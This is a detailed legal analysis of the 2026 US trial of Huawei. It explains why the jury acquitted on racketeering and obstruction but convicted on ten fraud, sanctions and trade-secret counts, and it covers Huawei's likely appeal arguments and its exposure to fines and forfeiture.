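Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in 1970 to fight organised crime. The Act makes it a separate offence to commit a series of crimes from a long list if they have a particular connection with an organisation, which the Act calls an enterprise. An enterprise can be a gang or a lawful company. In the 2020 indictment, the US Department of Justice defined the "Huawei Enterprise" as Huawei with its parents, affiliates and subsidiaries. It said the enterprise's main purpose was to make Huawei one of the most powerful brands in telecoms and consumer electronics, which would be a normal ambition for any manufacturer.

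The crimes must form a pattern, which requires at least two crimes from RICO's list, no more than ten years apart. The Supreme Court held in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989) that the crimes must also be related and either continue over time or threaten to. Prosecutors alleged wire fraud, bank fraud, obstruction of justice, witness tampering, trade secret theft, money laundering and copyright infringement. Sanctions violations are not on the list, so prosecutors brought Huawei's Iran business into this charge through the alleged lies to banks and movement of money.

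Finally, prosecutors must connect the crimes with the enterprise. They accused Huawei of conspiring to violate § 1962(a), which forbids people to invest income from a pattern of crimes they took part in. The usual short definition of racketeering conspiracy, an agreement to run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes, describes a different clause, § 1962(c). Congress wrote § 1962(a) with gangsters who bought legitimate businesses in mind. Huawei and its subsidiaries agreed to reinvest the proceeds in Huawei's own worldwide business, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged*.

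Prosecutors probably made this choice because § 1962(c) requires the defendant and the enterprise to be distinct, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Cedric Kushner Promotions v. King* (2001). That requirement can be difficult to meet when the defendant is the company at the centre of the enterprise. Federal appeals courts have generally not applied it to § 1962(a).

Huawei allegedly earned $22 million from products containing Quintel's antenna technology. If Huawei and its two American subsidiaries agreed to use such income to run the business, and the theft was part of a pattern of listed crimes, the agreement would be a crime even if nobody had yet spent the money. In *Salinas v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a RICO conspiracy requires no overt act and that a member need not agree to commit the listed crimes personally.

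The racketeering charge probably kept its 2020 form when prosecutors rewrote the indictment in April 2026, since MLex reported no change to it.

### One plan instead of many episodes

The racketeering charge linked acts that might seem unrelated to a juror, such as the sale of a copied router in 2002 and the clearing of a Skycom payment in 2013. It alleged that they were parts of one plan, in which stolen technology saved Huawei research costs, lies to banks let it keep moving money, and lies to courts and officials protected its access to the American market. Fierce Network reported that prosecutors favour RICO partly because it allows this broad framework and partly because it makes them sound tough.

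Prosecutors normally have five years to bring a federal charge, but RICO also lets them include older crimes in a racketeering pattern if the conspiracy continued into the five years before the charge. Much of the evidence against Huawei was more than five years old when prosecutors added the racketeering charge in 2020.

JD Supra's *DOJ Doubles Down On China Initiative With New RICO Charge Against Huawei* said that RICO cases usually target individuals, rarely a whole corporate group, and that the government essentially had to prove that crime regularly supported the group's business. A 2020 policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD said the indictment portrayed Huawei as "a fundamentally criminal enterprise". In 2025, Judge Donnelly found the racketeering allegations sufficient for a trial, Stempel reported.

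### What Huawei's leaders said to the FBI and Congress

Prosecutors did not have to prove that Huawei's founder or board directed the crimes, but a company-wide plan is more believable if Huawei's leaders took part.

FBI agents interviewed Ren Zhengfei in New York on 11 July 2007. According to the indictment, he told them that Huawei complied with all US export laws and had not dealt directly with any Iranian company. He said he thought it had sold equipment to a third party, possibly in Egypt, that had resold it to Iran. He also said that Cisco's chief executive would "testify" that Huawei had not violated intellectual property rights. At the trial, one of the agents described an interview in which Ren "played it cool", according to Law360's headline.

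The statement about Iran is more damaging than the one about Cisco. Huawei's parent company still owned Skycom at the time, and Ren's story about Egypt suggests he had some idea how Huawei equipment was reaching Iran, though he might not have known every foreign subsidiary's customers. His statement about Cisco is harder to call a plain lie because it was partly a boast about a lawsuit that had ended without a ruling for either side. Prosecutors never charged him over the interview.

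Five years later, on 13 September 2012, a Huawei senior vice president testified before the House intelligence committee, which was investigating whether Chinese telecoms companies threatened national security. He complained that "unsubstantiated, non-specific concerns" had damaged Huawei's American business. Prosecutors alleged that he gave false answers about Cisco and Iran, including that the disputed router code came from a third party and was already available on the internet. They also said that Huawei gave the committee a list of Iranian clients that left out large ones with government connections that Skycom served.

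The claim about the internet is hard to reconcile with the neutral expert's findings in the Cisco lawsuit, which Huawei had known about for years. But the executive may have been repeating what colleagues had told him, and he lied only if he knew his answer was false. Either way, the committee was not persuaded, and in its report that October it urged American companies to buy their network equipment from other suppliers.

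No count in the indictment charged anyone with lying to Congress or the FBI. Prosecutors included the statements in the racketeering allegations and listed them as overt acts in the trade secrets conspiracy and the conspiracy to defraud the United States. The jury convicted Huawei on both of those counts, but could have done so without deciding whether Ren or the senior vice president had lied.

Two other allegations linked Huawei's leadership more directly to the thefts. The indictment described the email that sent Motorola's confidential specification to Ren, and alleged that a Huawei engineer who visited CNEX in 2016 was acting on the orders of the company's rotating chairman (several executives take turns in the post). Both allegations were probably of limited use at trial, because prosecutors had narrowed their use of the Motorola episode and seem to have dropped CNEX.

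### The obstruction charge

Prosecutors alleged that Huawei and Huawei Device USA conspired between January 2017 and January 2019 to obstruct a grand jury investigation in Brooklyn. The companies allegedly tried to move witnesses who knew about the Iran business to China, where American investigators could not reach them, and to destroy and hide evidence in the United States. The indictment described only one attempted move in any detail, that of an employee in April 2018, and did not identify any particular file that was destroyed.

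The indictment also mentioned a Huawei manual labelled "Top Secret", which told certain people working for Huawei to hide their employment from foreign law enforcement officers. The manual suggests that Huawei was secretive, but its instruction was general and did not show how Huawei responded to the Brooklyn investigation. The indictment's other allegations of obstruction, such as the wiped Cisco routers and the misleading report to T-Mobile, concerned civil disputes. They were part of the racketeering charge, so the acquittal on the separate obstruction count does not clear Huawei of them.

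For the obstruction count, prosecutors had to prove that the companies agreed to act "corruptly", meaning with an improper purpose. An employer can legally bring staff home for business reasons or because it fears they will be arrested, but it commits a crime if it moves them to keep their evidence from a grand jury. The same flight to Shenzhen could fit either explanation, so the count depended heavily on proof of motive.

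The conduct also had to be connected to a particular official proceeding. In *United States v. Reich* (2007), the appeals court for New York held that the defendant must have been able to foresee that the conduct would affect that proceeding. This may be why the jurors asked about the Washington investigation in their note of 23 November, which Lee reported. If Huawei had been reacting to investigators in Washington, some jurors may have doubted that it meant to obstruct a grand jury in Brooklyn. But they may have decided for another reason.

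The note is the only public clue to the jurors' thinking. Lee (2026) reported in *VERDICTS* that they returned at 3 pm the next day with the two acquittals and ten convictions but gave no explanation.

### The closing arguments

Meredith Arfa told the jury that Huawei had pursued growth "by any means possible" for two decades, according to Li (2026), in *Tech company Huawei built its business on repeated crimes, prosecutors tell jurors*. She played a video of a Huawei employee removing part of T-Mobile's robot. She also compared Cisco's and Huawei's router code and showed that even an engineer's stray comment about someone called "Bob" appeared in both.

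Arfa used the bonus programme to connect those employees with management. She said that managers had paid for competitors' confidential information and that staff had boasted about it on an internal forum. The indictment had described only the programme's rules, but if she was right, employees had also used it. She argued that "the tone was set at the top". In her account, leaders lied to Congress and to banks while their employees learned that the company would reward dishonesty.

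Brian Heberlig argued that the breadth of the case counted against the prosecutors. Neumeister reported him as saying that they "began with guilt and worked backwards" and "moved the goalposts" when the evidence did not fit. He dismissed much of the case as "innuendo and facts ripped out of context", and some of the witnesses as former employees "with a bone to pick". He said Huawei had grown through engineering and investment, and had learned from the Cisco affair to build a culture of compliance.

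The timing weakens that last claim. The T-Mobile incident happened ten years after the Cisco recall and two months before Huawei launched the bonus programme. Heberlig said the two Huawei employees at T-Mobile were wrong but had only been trying to get the company's phones through the carrier's tests. That was a sensible reply to the racketeering charge, because it described a local problem with a local motive. But it could hurt Huawei on the trade secrets count, because a company is liable for employees who break the law while doing their jobs and trying to help it.

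### How could the jury convict on the crimes and acquit on racketeering?

Only four of the ten convictions fall directly under statutes that prosecutors listed in the racketeering charge: bank fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and money laundering conspiracy. Three more are for conspiring to commit fraud. The conspiracy statute used for those three is not on the list, although the frauds themselves are. The two sanctions convictions and the conviction for conspiracy to defraud the United States could not count towards the pattern of racketeering that RICO requires.

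The jurors could have found enough listed crimes and still acquitted, because prosecutors also had to prove an agreement to invest the income. The indictment counted savings on research as income, though the word more naturally describes money from sales. Its only figure for income from a theft was the $22 million from Quintel's technology. Its only detailed explanation of how deceiving a bank produced income for the business concerned the alleged lies of 2017 to 2019, and prosecutors had probably dropped the counts about those lies before the trial.

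In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court left open whether § 1962(a) covers investments made outside the United States. If it covers only domestic investments, prosecutors had to prove an agreement to invest the income in the United States, not only in China.

The trade secrets evidence had its own weakness because Congress did not add trade secret theft to RICO's list of qualifying crimes until May 2016, years after the events at Cisco, Quintel and T-Mobile. Prosecutors could still argue that the conspiracy had continued after the change, and they could describe some of the same conduct as wire fraud or copyright infringement, which were already on the list. But this made the charge harder to present simply.

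The jurors may instead have thought the crimes were real but unrelated, or some may have accepted an acquittal on the largest charge in return for convictions on the others. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Powell* (1984) that a jury's verdicts on different counts need not be consistent, partly because courts can't tell whether an odd acquittal reflects a finding of fact, a compromise or leniency.

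### Did the acquittal repudiate the government's case?

Outside the courthouse, Heberlig called the racketeering verdict a "profound rejection" of the government's story that Huawei was corrupt from top to bottom, Sisak and Neumeister reported. He supported this with a good argument, that racketeering was the "only count that brought all of the allegations together", according to Inquisitr's *Jury clears Huawei of racketeering but convicts it of bank fraud* (2026). Prosecutors had chosen to present Huawei's history as one criminal plan and spent weeks on it, but the jury acquitted the companies of racketeering. Prosecutors cannot appeal against the acquittal or try the companies again on the same charge.

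Huawei went further in its statement, saying the acquittal "confirms that these allegations lack factual basis". That is very hard to accept, because almost every factual paragraph behind the racketeering charge in the 2020 indictment also supported either the trade secrets conspiracy or the conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the jury convicted Huawei of both. The jurors did not have to believe every paragraph, but they cannot have thought the whole account was baseless.

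Heberlig also described the two acquittals as a vindication of Huawei's "good-faith compliance culture". But the jury had just convicted Huawei of wilfully breaking US sanctions and of a bank fraud in which Meng, its chief financial officer, gave the best-known presentation. One executive's dishonesty does not show that the whole company is corrupt, but Meng was one of its most senior leaders and still had her job during the trial.

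Frank read the acquittal as a rejection of the claim that Huawei "had operated as a criminal enterprise". That fairly describes what the lawyers argued about, but the legal question was more technical. Jurors who thought Huawei thoroughly dishonest could still have acquitted it if they doubted there was an agreement to invest criminal income. The ten convictions also don't prove Arfa's account of a company that taught its staff to cheat for 20 years. The jury could have convicted Huawei based on Skycom's payments, Meng's statements and a few of the technology episodes, without accepting that one plan connected them all.

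## Is Huawei right that the convictions lack legal and factual merit?

Huawei is unlikely to persuade a court that the evidence was too weak, because judges rarely overrule a jury on the facts. It has a better chance with legal arguments. The most serious one concerns the four convictions for defrauding banks, because it is unclear whether the fraud statutes protect access to banking services as property. A time limit could also threaten the trade secrets conviction, if Huawei raised it before or during the trial. The sanctions convictions look much harder to overturn.

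### What Huawei, Beijing and Washington said

In *Statement on the Jury Verdict* (November 2026), Huawei welcomed the racketeering acquittal and called the remaining charges "equally without legal or factual merit", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Huawei says US conviction 'without legal or factual merit'*. It promised to review the verdicts and take "all necessary legal actions".

Most of the statement is about technology. Huawei dismissed the trade secret allegations as old civil disputes and said that it held more than 165,000 patents and had spent over $270 billion on research and development since 2007, according to the Chinese text that 超角度 reproduced. Those figures show that Huawei invents a great deal, but such a company can still copy a competitor's router code.

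Huawei did not mention Iran, Skycom, banks or sanctions in its statement, although eight of the ten convictions concern them. Its lawyers had answered those charges at trial by arguing that the banks knew about the Iranian business.

The Chinese government did not discuss the evidence either. It said it "firmly opposes the US suppressing and containing Chinese enterprises", according to AFP's *Beijing slams US for 'suppressing' Chinese firms after Huawei conviction* (2026). Haberler's *Çin hükümeti, Huawei'nin ABD'de 10 suçlamadan mahkum edilmesine tepki gösterdi* (2026) identified the speaker as Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun.

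The Justice Department said Huawei had lied to banks, journalists and the US government by denying that it helped Iran's government, military or intelligence services. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said Huawei and its subsidiaries had done business in the United States "on the basis of lies and theft" for decades. Another senior official, Tysen Duva, spoke of "corrupt foreign corporations that lie, cheat, and steal to get ahead".

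The jury's findings were narrower than that. It convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets, not of completed theft, and it did not have to decide whether Huawei had helped Iran's military. Blanche's claim about decades of wrongdoing is also close to what prosecutors argued to support the racketeering charge, on which the jury acquitted Huawei.

### Why the facts are hard to reopen

When Huawei says the convictions lack factual merit, it means that the evidence did not prove the crimes. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), a judge considering that objection must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. She must reject the objection if any rational juror could have found every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, even if she would have acquitted.

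Huawei argues that HSBC knew about Skycom, and the defence showed the jury bank documents to support this. The prosecution called a former HSBC executive who said Meng Wanzhou's assurances had misled him. If a rational juror could have believed the executive, a reviewing court has to assume that the jury did, so Huawei cannot win by showing that its documents were more convincing.

The trial judge has somewhat more freedom when a defendant asks for a new trial, because she may then weigh the evidence herself. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in *United States v. Archer* (2020) that judges should still defer to the jury unless the evidence weighs heavily against the verdict.

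Huawei might also challenge the convictions' legal merit by arguing that, even if everything the witnesses said were true, the conduct they described was not a crime under the statute. Appeals judges decide such questions without deferring to the trial judge's answer. They also decide for themselves whether she explained the law correctly to the jury.

A legal mistake can do more damage to a verdict than a gap in the evidence. Suppose the jurors could have convicted Huawei of fraud on either of two theories and did not say which they accepted. If one theory lacked evidence, the conviction normally stands, because courts assume that jurors can recognise a lack of proof (*Griffin v. United States*, 1991). If one theory was legally invalid, the conviction can be overturned under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Yates v. United States* (1957), because jurors cannot tell that the judge has misstated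 the law. The conviction still stands if prosecutors show that the mistake was harmless.

Huawei usually needs to have raised a legal objection before or during the trial to rely on it on appeal. For most objections it didn't raise, the appeals court will step in only if the error was plain and affected the outcome.

### The arguments Huawei could use

Huawei has not yet stated its grounds for appeal. Its earlier motions are the best guide, and the table below separates the arguments it has already made from one that follows from the dates in the case.

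| Argument | Did Huawei raise it before the verdict? | Judge Donnelly's answer | Convictions most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct was foreign | Yes, in its 2024 motion to dismiss | July 2025: mainly a question for trial, and the indictment alleged enough domestic conduct | Fraud against banks |
| The banks lost no property that fraud law protects | Yes, in the same motion | July 2025: she let the charges stand | Fraud against banks |
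| The technology charges came too late | Not in press accounts of its motions | None reported | The two technology conspiracies |
| The jury should not have heard Meng's statement | Yes, before trial | June 2026: prosecutors could use it | The bank and sanctions counts |
| One jury should not have heard the whole case | Yes, before trial | July 2025: she refused to split it | Potentially all |

### Dealings between foreign companies

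Huawei argued in its motion to dismiss that several fraud counts concerned foreign statements between foreign parties, with only incidental use of American wires, according to American Banker's *Judge clears way for Huawei bank fraud trial*. The obvious example is Meng's presentation to HSBC. Meng, a Chinese executive, spoke in Chinese in Hong Kong to a banker from a group headquartered in London.

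Courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Second Circuit held in *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019) that wire fraud is domestic if the defendant used American wires as a core component of the scheme. An email that happened to pass through an American server would probably not be enough.

In July 2025 Donnelly replied that the reach of a statute is typically a question for trial. She nevertheless found that prosecutors had alleged "a domestic application of the wire and bank fraud statutes", pointing to schemes aimed at "American citizens and interests" through the banks' American subsidiaries and dollar clearing. Stempel also quoted her as writing that Skycom "ultimately stood to benefit, in a roundabout way" from more than $100 million of transfers through the US financial system.

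That ruling took the indictment's allegations as true, so Huawei can now ask whether the trial evidence matched them. In the 2019 version of the wire fraud charge, the US Department of Justice described messages that banks sent "from outside of the United States through the United States". The word "through" helps Huawei a little, because it suggests that the money was only passing through the country. But dollar clearing required an American bank, and prosecutors said it was one of the services Huawei lied to keep. In *United States v. Napout* (2020), the Second Circuit rejected a similar objection when it upheld the wire fraud convictions of South American football officials who took bribes partly through American banks.

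The argument is even weaker for other counts. The sanctions offences depend on a service that an American bank performed in the United States. Congress also extended the trade secrets statute to conduct abroad if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the offence, and Huawei's engineer measured T-Mobile's robot near Seattle.

### Is access to a bank "property"?

Federal fraud law protects money and property, not honesty in general. For years the Second Circuit let prosecutors treat a victim's right to control its assets as property. Under this "right to control" theory, a person could commit fraud by depriving a business of information it needed to make economic decisions, even if the business got what it paid for.

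The theory suited cases in which customers lied to banks. In *United States v. Lebedev* (2019), the Second Circuit used it to uphold the conviction of a man who helped a bitcoin exchange disguise its transactions from banks. The disguise, like Huawei's alleged lies, kept banks handling payments they might otherwise have refused.

In May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory in *Ciminelli v. United States*, a case about rigged construction contracts in Buffalo. It held that information valuable for making a decision is not property in the traditional sense. Two weeks later, Huawei's lawyers told Donnelly they would use the decision, Bishop reported in *Huawei To Lean On Ciminelli In Bid To Dodge Fraud Charges* (2023). In November 2024 they argued that the bank fraud counts rested on the rejected theory, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China's Huawei Tech seeks dismissal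 of US criminal charges* (2024).

The Supreme Court then moved the law partly back in prosecutors' favour in *Kousisis v. United States*, decided on 22 May 2025, about six weeks before Donnelly ruled on the motion. A contractor had won painting work on public projects in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting and argued that the state had lost nothing. The Court upheld the fraud convictions and held that someone who uses an important lie to make a victim hand over money or property can be guilty of fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss.

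*Kousisis* rules out one possible defence, that HSBC earned its usual fees and got its money back. But the defendant must still have tried to obtain money or property, and Huawei still has an argument on that point. The painting contractor in *Kousisis* received millions of dollars from the state, while it is less clear what Huawei received from its banks.

If the property at issue is a loan, *Kousisis* fits well, because a loan is money. Clearing is a harder case, because the American bank provided a useful service but did not give Huawei any of the bank's own money. Prosecutors can argue that a bank has property rights in the deposits it holds, which the Supreme Court accepted in *Shaw v. United States*, and that Huawei deceived the bank into releasing those funds. Huawei can reply that Skycom was spending its own dollars.

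After the verdict, the Justice Department said Huawei had lied to get both "billions of U.S. dollars" and access to dollar clearing. If Donnelly told the jurors that either was enough, and the appeals court decides that access to clearing is not property, the rule in *Yates* could threaten the fraud convictions. Prosecutors would then have to show that the jury would have convicted on the money alone.

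The charge of conspiring to defraud technology companies by wire raises a similar question. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), decided four weeks after Donnelly's dismissal ruling, the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a manager at a digital art marketplace who had traded on confidential plans. The trial judge had wrongly allowed the jury to treat information as property even if it had no commercial value to the company. The decision probably helps Huawei less, since Cisco's source code and Quintel's antenna technology had obvious commercial value.

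Even a complete victory on *Ciminelli* would leave most of the verdict in place. It would directly affect the four convictions for defrauding banks or conspiring to do so. The sanctions offences don't require a loss of property, and neither does conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving its sanctions agency. The money laundering charge depended on the sanctions offence, not on bank fraud.

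### Old events and time limits

Huawei's complaint that the evidence is old is not in itself a legal defence, but the usual five-year limit on federal charges could help the company. Prosecutors have ten years for bank fraud and for wire fraud that affects a bank, so those counts are fairly safe from a challenge over timing. They filed the case on 22 August 2018, exactly five years after Meng's presentation to HSBC, possibly with the shorter limit in mind.

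The trade secrets conspiracy charge is more open to challenge under the five-year time limit. Prosecutors first brought it on 13 February 2020, so they needed at least one act in furtherance of the conspiracy after 13 February 2015. The events at Cisco, Motorola and Fujitsu were over by 2004, and T-Mobile's dispute with Huawei had moved to the courts by the end of 2014. The clearest acts inside the limit involved the storage company CNEX in 2015 and later, but CNEX seems to have dropped out of the case before the trial.

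Prosecutors have two possible answers. They alleged that Huawei earned money from products containing Quintel's technology until 2016, and the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Salmonese* (2003) that a conspiracy to make money can last until its members collect the expected profit. It later limited that rule in *United States v. Grimm* (2013), refusing to extend a bid-rigging conspiracy through years of routine payments under contracts already signed. A court could apply either ruling to ordinary antenna sales. A judge can also suspend the time limit for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence they have officially requested from another country. A full three-year suspension would bring the robot allegations within the time limit.

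Other evidence, such as the testimony about Amazon's code, may also fill the gap, depending on when the events took place. If Huawei did not raise the time limit in the trial court, the argument will almost certainly fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Musacchio v. United States* (2016) that a defendant cannot successfully raise the ordinary five-year limit for the first time on appeal.

### Meng's statement and the joint trial

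The 2025 dismissal ruling did not address Meng's admissions. In June 2026, Donnelly let prosecutors use them, partly on the grounds that Huawei had adopted the statement, according to The Next Web's *Huawei CFO's admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*.

Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's ruling on whether evidence is admissible, but it is doubtful that Huawei adopted Meng Wanzhou's statement. Huawei's *Media Statement on Meng Wanzhou's DPA with the US DOJ*, issued in response to her 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, said the company would "continue to defend itself" in Brooklyn. A company that had just agreed with a confession would not normally say that.

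Huawei also has a constitutional argument. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's formal accusation unless the defendant has had a chance to question the witness. Meng's statement, which she negotiated with prosecutors, looks like such an accusation. The government answers that a company speaks through its executives, and that a defendant has no right to confront itself. That answer is convincing for an email Meng wrote as part of her job, but less convincing for a statement she made to secure her own freedom.

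If the appeals court found a constitutional error, prosecutors would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that it did not affect the verdict. They could point to Meng's slides, the HSBC executive and the Skycom engineer. Huawei could point to the opening statement, in which, according to Law360, prosecutors presented the deal as sealing the company's fate.

Huawei may also argue again that one jury should not have heard about both Iran and stolen technology. It lost that argument in July 2025, MLex reported. The racketeering charge was the main reason to try the two subjects together, and the jury acquitted on it. But appeals courts rarely reverse decisions to try charges together, and the split verdict suggests that the jurors could consider the charges separately.

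### Was the prosecution political?

Huawei has said for years that the prosecution is political. When prosecutors expanded the case, Huawei (2020) called the new charges "political persecution, plain and simple" and part of a campaign that used every legislative, judicial and diplomatic tool. In its 2024 motion, it described itself as "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime" and tied the conspiracy charge to the "ill-founded" China Initiative.

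The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018, the year it filed this case, to fight Chinese theft of intellectual property. President Joe Biden's administration ended it in 2022 after critics said that it amounted to racial profiling and frightened scientists away from research. This history makes it reasonable for Huawei to suspect that politics played a part in its prosecution, as does Donald Trump's remark in 2018 that he might intervene in Meng's case to get a trade deal.

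Members of Congress also went well beyond the charges. On the day of the 2020 indictment, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and its leading Democrat denounced Huawei's "state-directed and criminal enterprise" (Warner and Burr (2020), in *Statement of Sens. Warner and Burr on Eastern District of New York*). Prosecutors had not charged Huawei with acting on orders from the Chinese state. The jury decided nothing about spying or the safety of Huawei's networks, so its verdict did not validate Washington's security case against Huawei in law. The Next Web had predicted before the trial that a conviction would do so.

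There is also good evidence against a purely political explanation. The Biden administration abandoned the China Initiative but continued the Huawei case. American prosecutors had pursued European banks over Iran before they charged Huawei, and BNP Paribas paid far more than most defendants do. The trial took place when Trump wanted good relations with Beijing. He had met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the week before the verdict and called the relationship "fantastic", AFP reported.

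The Justice Department does not bring every Chinese company accused of stealing technology to trial. In July 2026 it permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A sceptic could still take the dismissal as more evidence that politics decides which cases survive.

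A political motive matters less on appeal than the public argument suggests, because a prosecutor who has one can still bring a well-founded charge. To have a case thrown out for selective prosecution, a defendant must raise the claim before trial and show that the government chose it for an improper reason, such as nationality, and did not prosecute similar offenders (*United States v. Armstrong*, 1996). The European bank cases would make it difficult for Huawei to show that similar offenders were left alone.

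Huawei's defenders have a stronger complaint about how the evidence was selected. Sisak and Neumeister reported that Huawei's lawyers had told the jury the episodes were isolated, and that Heberlig noted the Cisco code was more than two decades old. Those points are fair for the technology evidence, most of which came from events before 2015. They apply less well to the Iran evidence, because the chief financial officer and the treasurer were among those who made the disputed statements.

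The jurors heard this criticism at length. They acquitted Huawei of the two charges that depended most on a corporate plan or an improper motive, and convicted it on the other ten. A jury that wanted to punish a Chinese company would probably have convicted on everything. The split verdict makes the claim that politics decided the outcome much harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that the jurors got each count right, since a split verdict can also be a compromise.

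### The steps before and after sentencing

Huawei can first ask Donnelly to acquit it on some or all of the ten counts despite the verdict, or to order a new trial. The federal rules allow 14 days for both motions, which puts the deadline at 8 December 2026 unless she extends it, as judges often do after a long trial. She rejected several of Huawei's arguments in 2025, when she had only the indictment to consider, but she can now consider the legal objections against a full trial record.

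If the judge acquitted Huawei on a count where the jury had convicted it, prosecutors could appeal, because a higher court could restore the guilty verdict without a second trial. They cannot appeal the jury's own acquittals.

Huawei generally cannot appeal its convictions until Donnelly enters a final judgment, which will follow the sentencing in September 2027. It will then have 14 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal, and a panel of three Second Circuit judges will normally decide the case on written arguments and a short hearing. The trial record covers eleven weeks, so a decision before the second half of 2028 would be quick. The losing side could then ask the full Second Circuit or the Supreme Court to hear the case, though both refuse most such requests.

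## What penalties can the court impose?

Judge Donnelly has set sentencing for 14 September 2027, according to 星島日報's *華為在美被裁定10項罪名成立 明年9月判刑* (2026). Freifeld wrote on the day of the verdict that it was not immediately clear what penalties Huawei would face, while Sisak and Neumeister reported that they could reach billions of dollars but gave no calculation. The fixed maximum fines for Huawei's ten convictions total about $12.5 million, less than its average hourly revenue in 2024, when it took in about $118 billion. A total in the billions would probably have to come from forfeiture, the surrender to the government of property gained through or used in a crime.

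The Dispute Index lists fines, forfeiture and restitution to victims as the penalties the companies face. Donnelly can also put them on probation.

### The maximum fines

The statutes that define some of these offences set a maximum fine. For the others, a general statute (18 U.S.C. § 3571) allows a fine of up to $500,000 when a company commits a felony. The US Department of Justice gave the same limit for wire fraud in the separate Seattle case.

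| Conviction | Fixed maximum for a company | Special higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | $5 million | Three times the value of the stolen secret to the company |
| Conspiracy to defraud technology companies by wire | $500,000 | None |
| Bank fraud, and conspiracy to commit it | $1 million each | None |
| Wire fraud against banks, and conspiracy to commit it | $1 million each if the fraud affected a bank, otherwise $500,000 | None |
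| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | $500,000 | None |
| Breaking the Iran sanctions, and conspiracy to do so | $1 million each | None |
| Money laundering conspiracy | $500,000 | Twice the value of the money moved |

Each subsidiary has only the two technology convictions, so its fixed maximum is $5.5 million. The four companies together could owe up to $29 million.

The general statute also sets an alternative limit for every count, equal to twice the gross gain from the offence or twice the gross loss to its victims, whichever is greater. A judge may decline to use it if the calculation would make sentencing too long or complicated. The higher limit for trade-secret counts is based on the secret's value, which includes the research costs the company avoided by stealing it. Congress added that trade-secret limit in May 2016, after most of the events in the Huawei case, so prosecutors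 would have to show that the conspiracy continued beyond that date.

### Did the jury find any amounts?

In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A gas company had stored mercury without a permit, an offense with a maximum fine of $50,000 a day. The jury convicted the company without deciding how many days the violation had lasted. The trial judge found that it had lasted 762 days, which raised the maximum to $38.1 million, but the Supreme Court ruled that the jury had to make that finding.

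The same rule covers gain, loss, the value of a trade secret and the amount of money laundered. Published accounts of the Huawei verdict give only findings of guilty and not guilty, and mention no amounts or second phase of the trial in which the jury might have decided them. The 2020 indictment did not state a total gain or loss for any count. If the jury made no such findings, Donnelly is probably limited to the fixed maximums. Prosecutors could ask for a new jury to decide the amounts, but Huawei would object that they should have asked the first jury.

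Something similar happened to the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, which prosecutors charged after a gas pipeline exploded and killed eight people. They sought a fine of up to $562 million under the rule that allows fines of twice the gain or loss, but dropped that request in 2016 while the jury was deliberating. The jury convicted the company on six counts, and the judge fined it $3 million, the most he could impose after prosecutors dropped the request.

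### The guidelines and the acquittals

Federal judges consult advisory sentencing guidelines when choosing a sentence. For a company, the base fine is the gain from the offence, the loss it caused or a figure from a table of offence levels, whichever is largest. The court then multiplies the base fine according to how blameworthy the company was.

Huawei would score ten points on that measure. Every company starts with five, and one with at least 5,000 employees gets five more if a senior leader took part in the offence. Huawei meets both conditions because of its size and Meng Wanzhou's false statements to HSBC. At ten points, the guidelines recommend two to four times the base fine. They have no such formula for the sanctions offences, and they cannot raise a fine above the legal maximum. The guidelines may therefore recommend a much larger fine than Donnelly can impose.

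She must also consider whether the company disciplined the people responsible. Huawei can point to the employees it reprimanded or dismissed over the technology episodes. That argument is much weaker for the bank fraud, because Meng kept her job.

The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Watts* (1997) that a judge could increase a guideline sentence for conduct of which the jury had acquitted the defendant, if the judge thought it more likely than not that the conduct had happened. Since November 2024, the guidelines have excluded acquitted conduct from the calculation unless it also helps to establish an offence of which the jury convicted the defendant.

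That exception could matter a great deal, because most of the facts behind the racketeering charge, and some of the alleged obstruction, also supported counts that ended in convictions. In the 2020 indictment, the US Department of Justice listed the attempt to move an employee to China as an overt act in the conspiracy to defraud the United States.

Obstruction would normally add three points to a company's score. But the top multipliers apply to any score of ten or more, so the extra points would probably make no difference to Huawei. The new rule limits only the guideline calculation, so Donnelly may still consider acquitted conduct when she chooses the final sentence, although that would give Huawei another argument on appeal.

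### How forfeiture could reach billions

The US Department of Justice gave notice in the 2020 indictment of the forfeiture it would seek on each count:

- For the fraud and sanctions counts, it wanted the proceeds, meaning property that the defendants obtained directly or indirectly through the offence.
- For the trade secrets conspiracy, it wanted the proceeds and any property used to commit the offence.
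- For money laundering, it wanted all property "involved in" the offence, which can include money that was clean to begin with.

If the original property is out of reach or mixed with other money, the government can take other property of the same value.

The rule in *Southern Union* does not help Huawei with forfeiture, because the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Stevenson* (2016) that a judge may decide the amount, and prosecutors need only show that their figure is more likely than not to be right. In a bank fraud case, *United States v. Peters* (2013), the same court held that "proceeds" means everything the defendant received, not just its profit. A company that lied to get a loan could therefore have to forfeit the whole loan. In *United States v. Newman* (2011), the appeals court for the western states refused to reduce a forfeiture even though borrowers had repaid some of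 the money.

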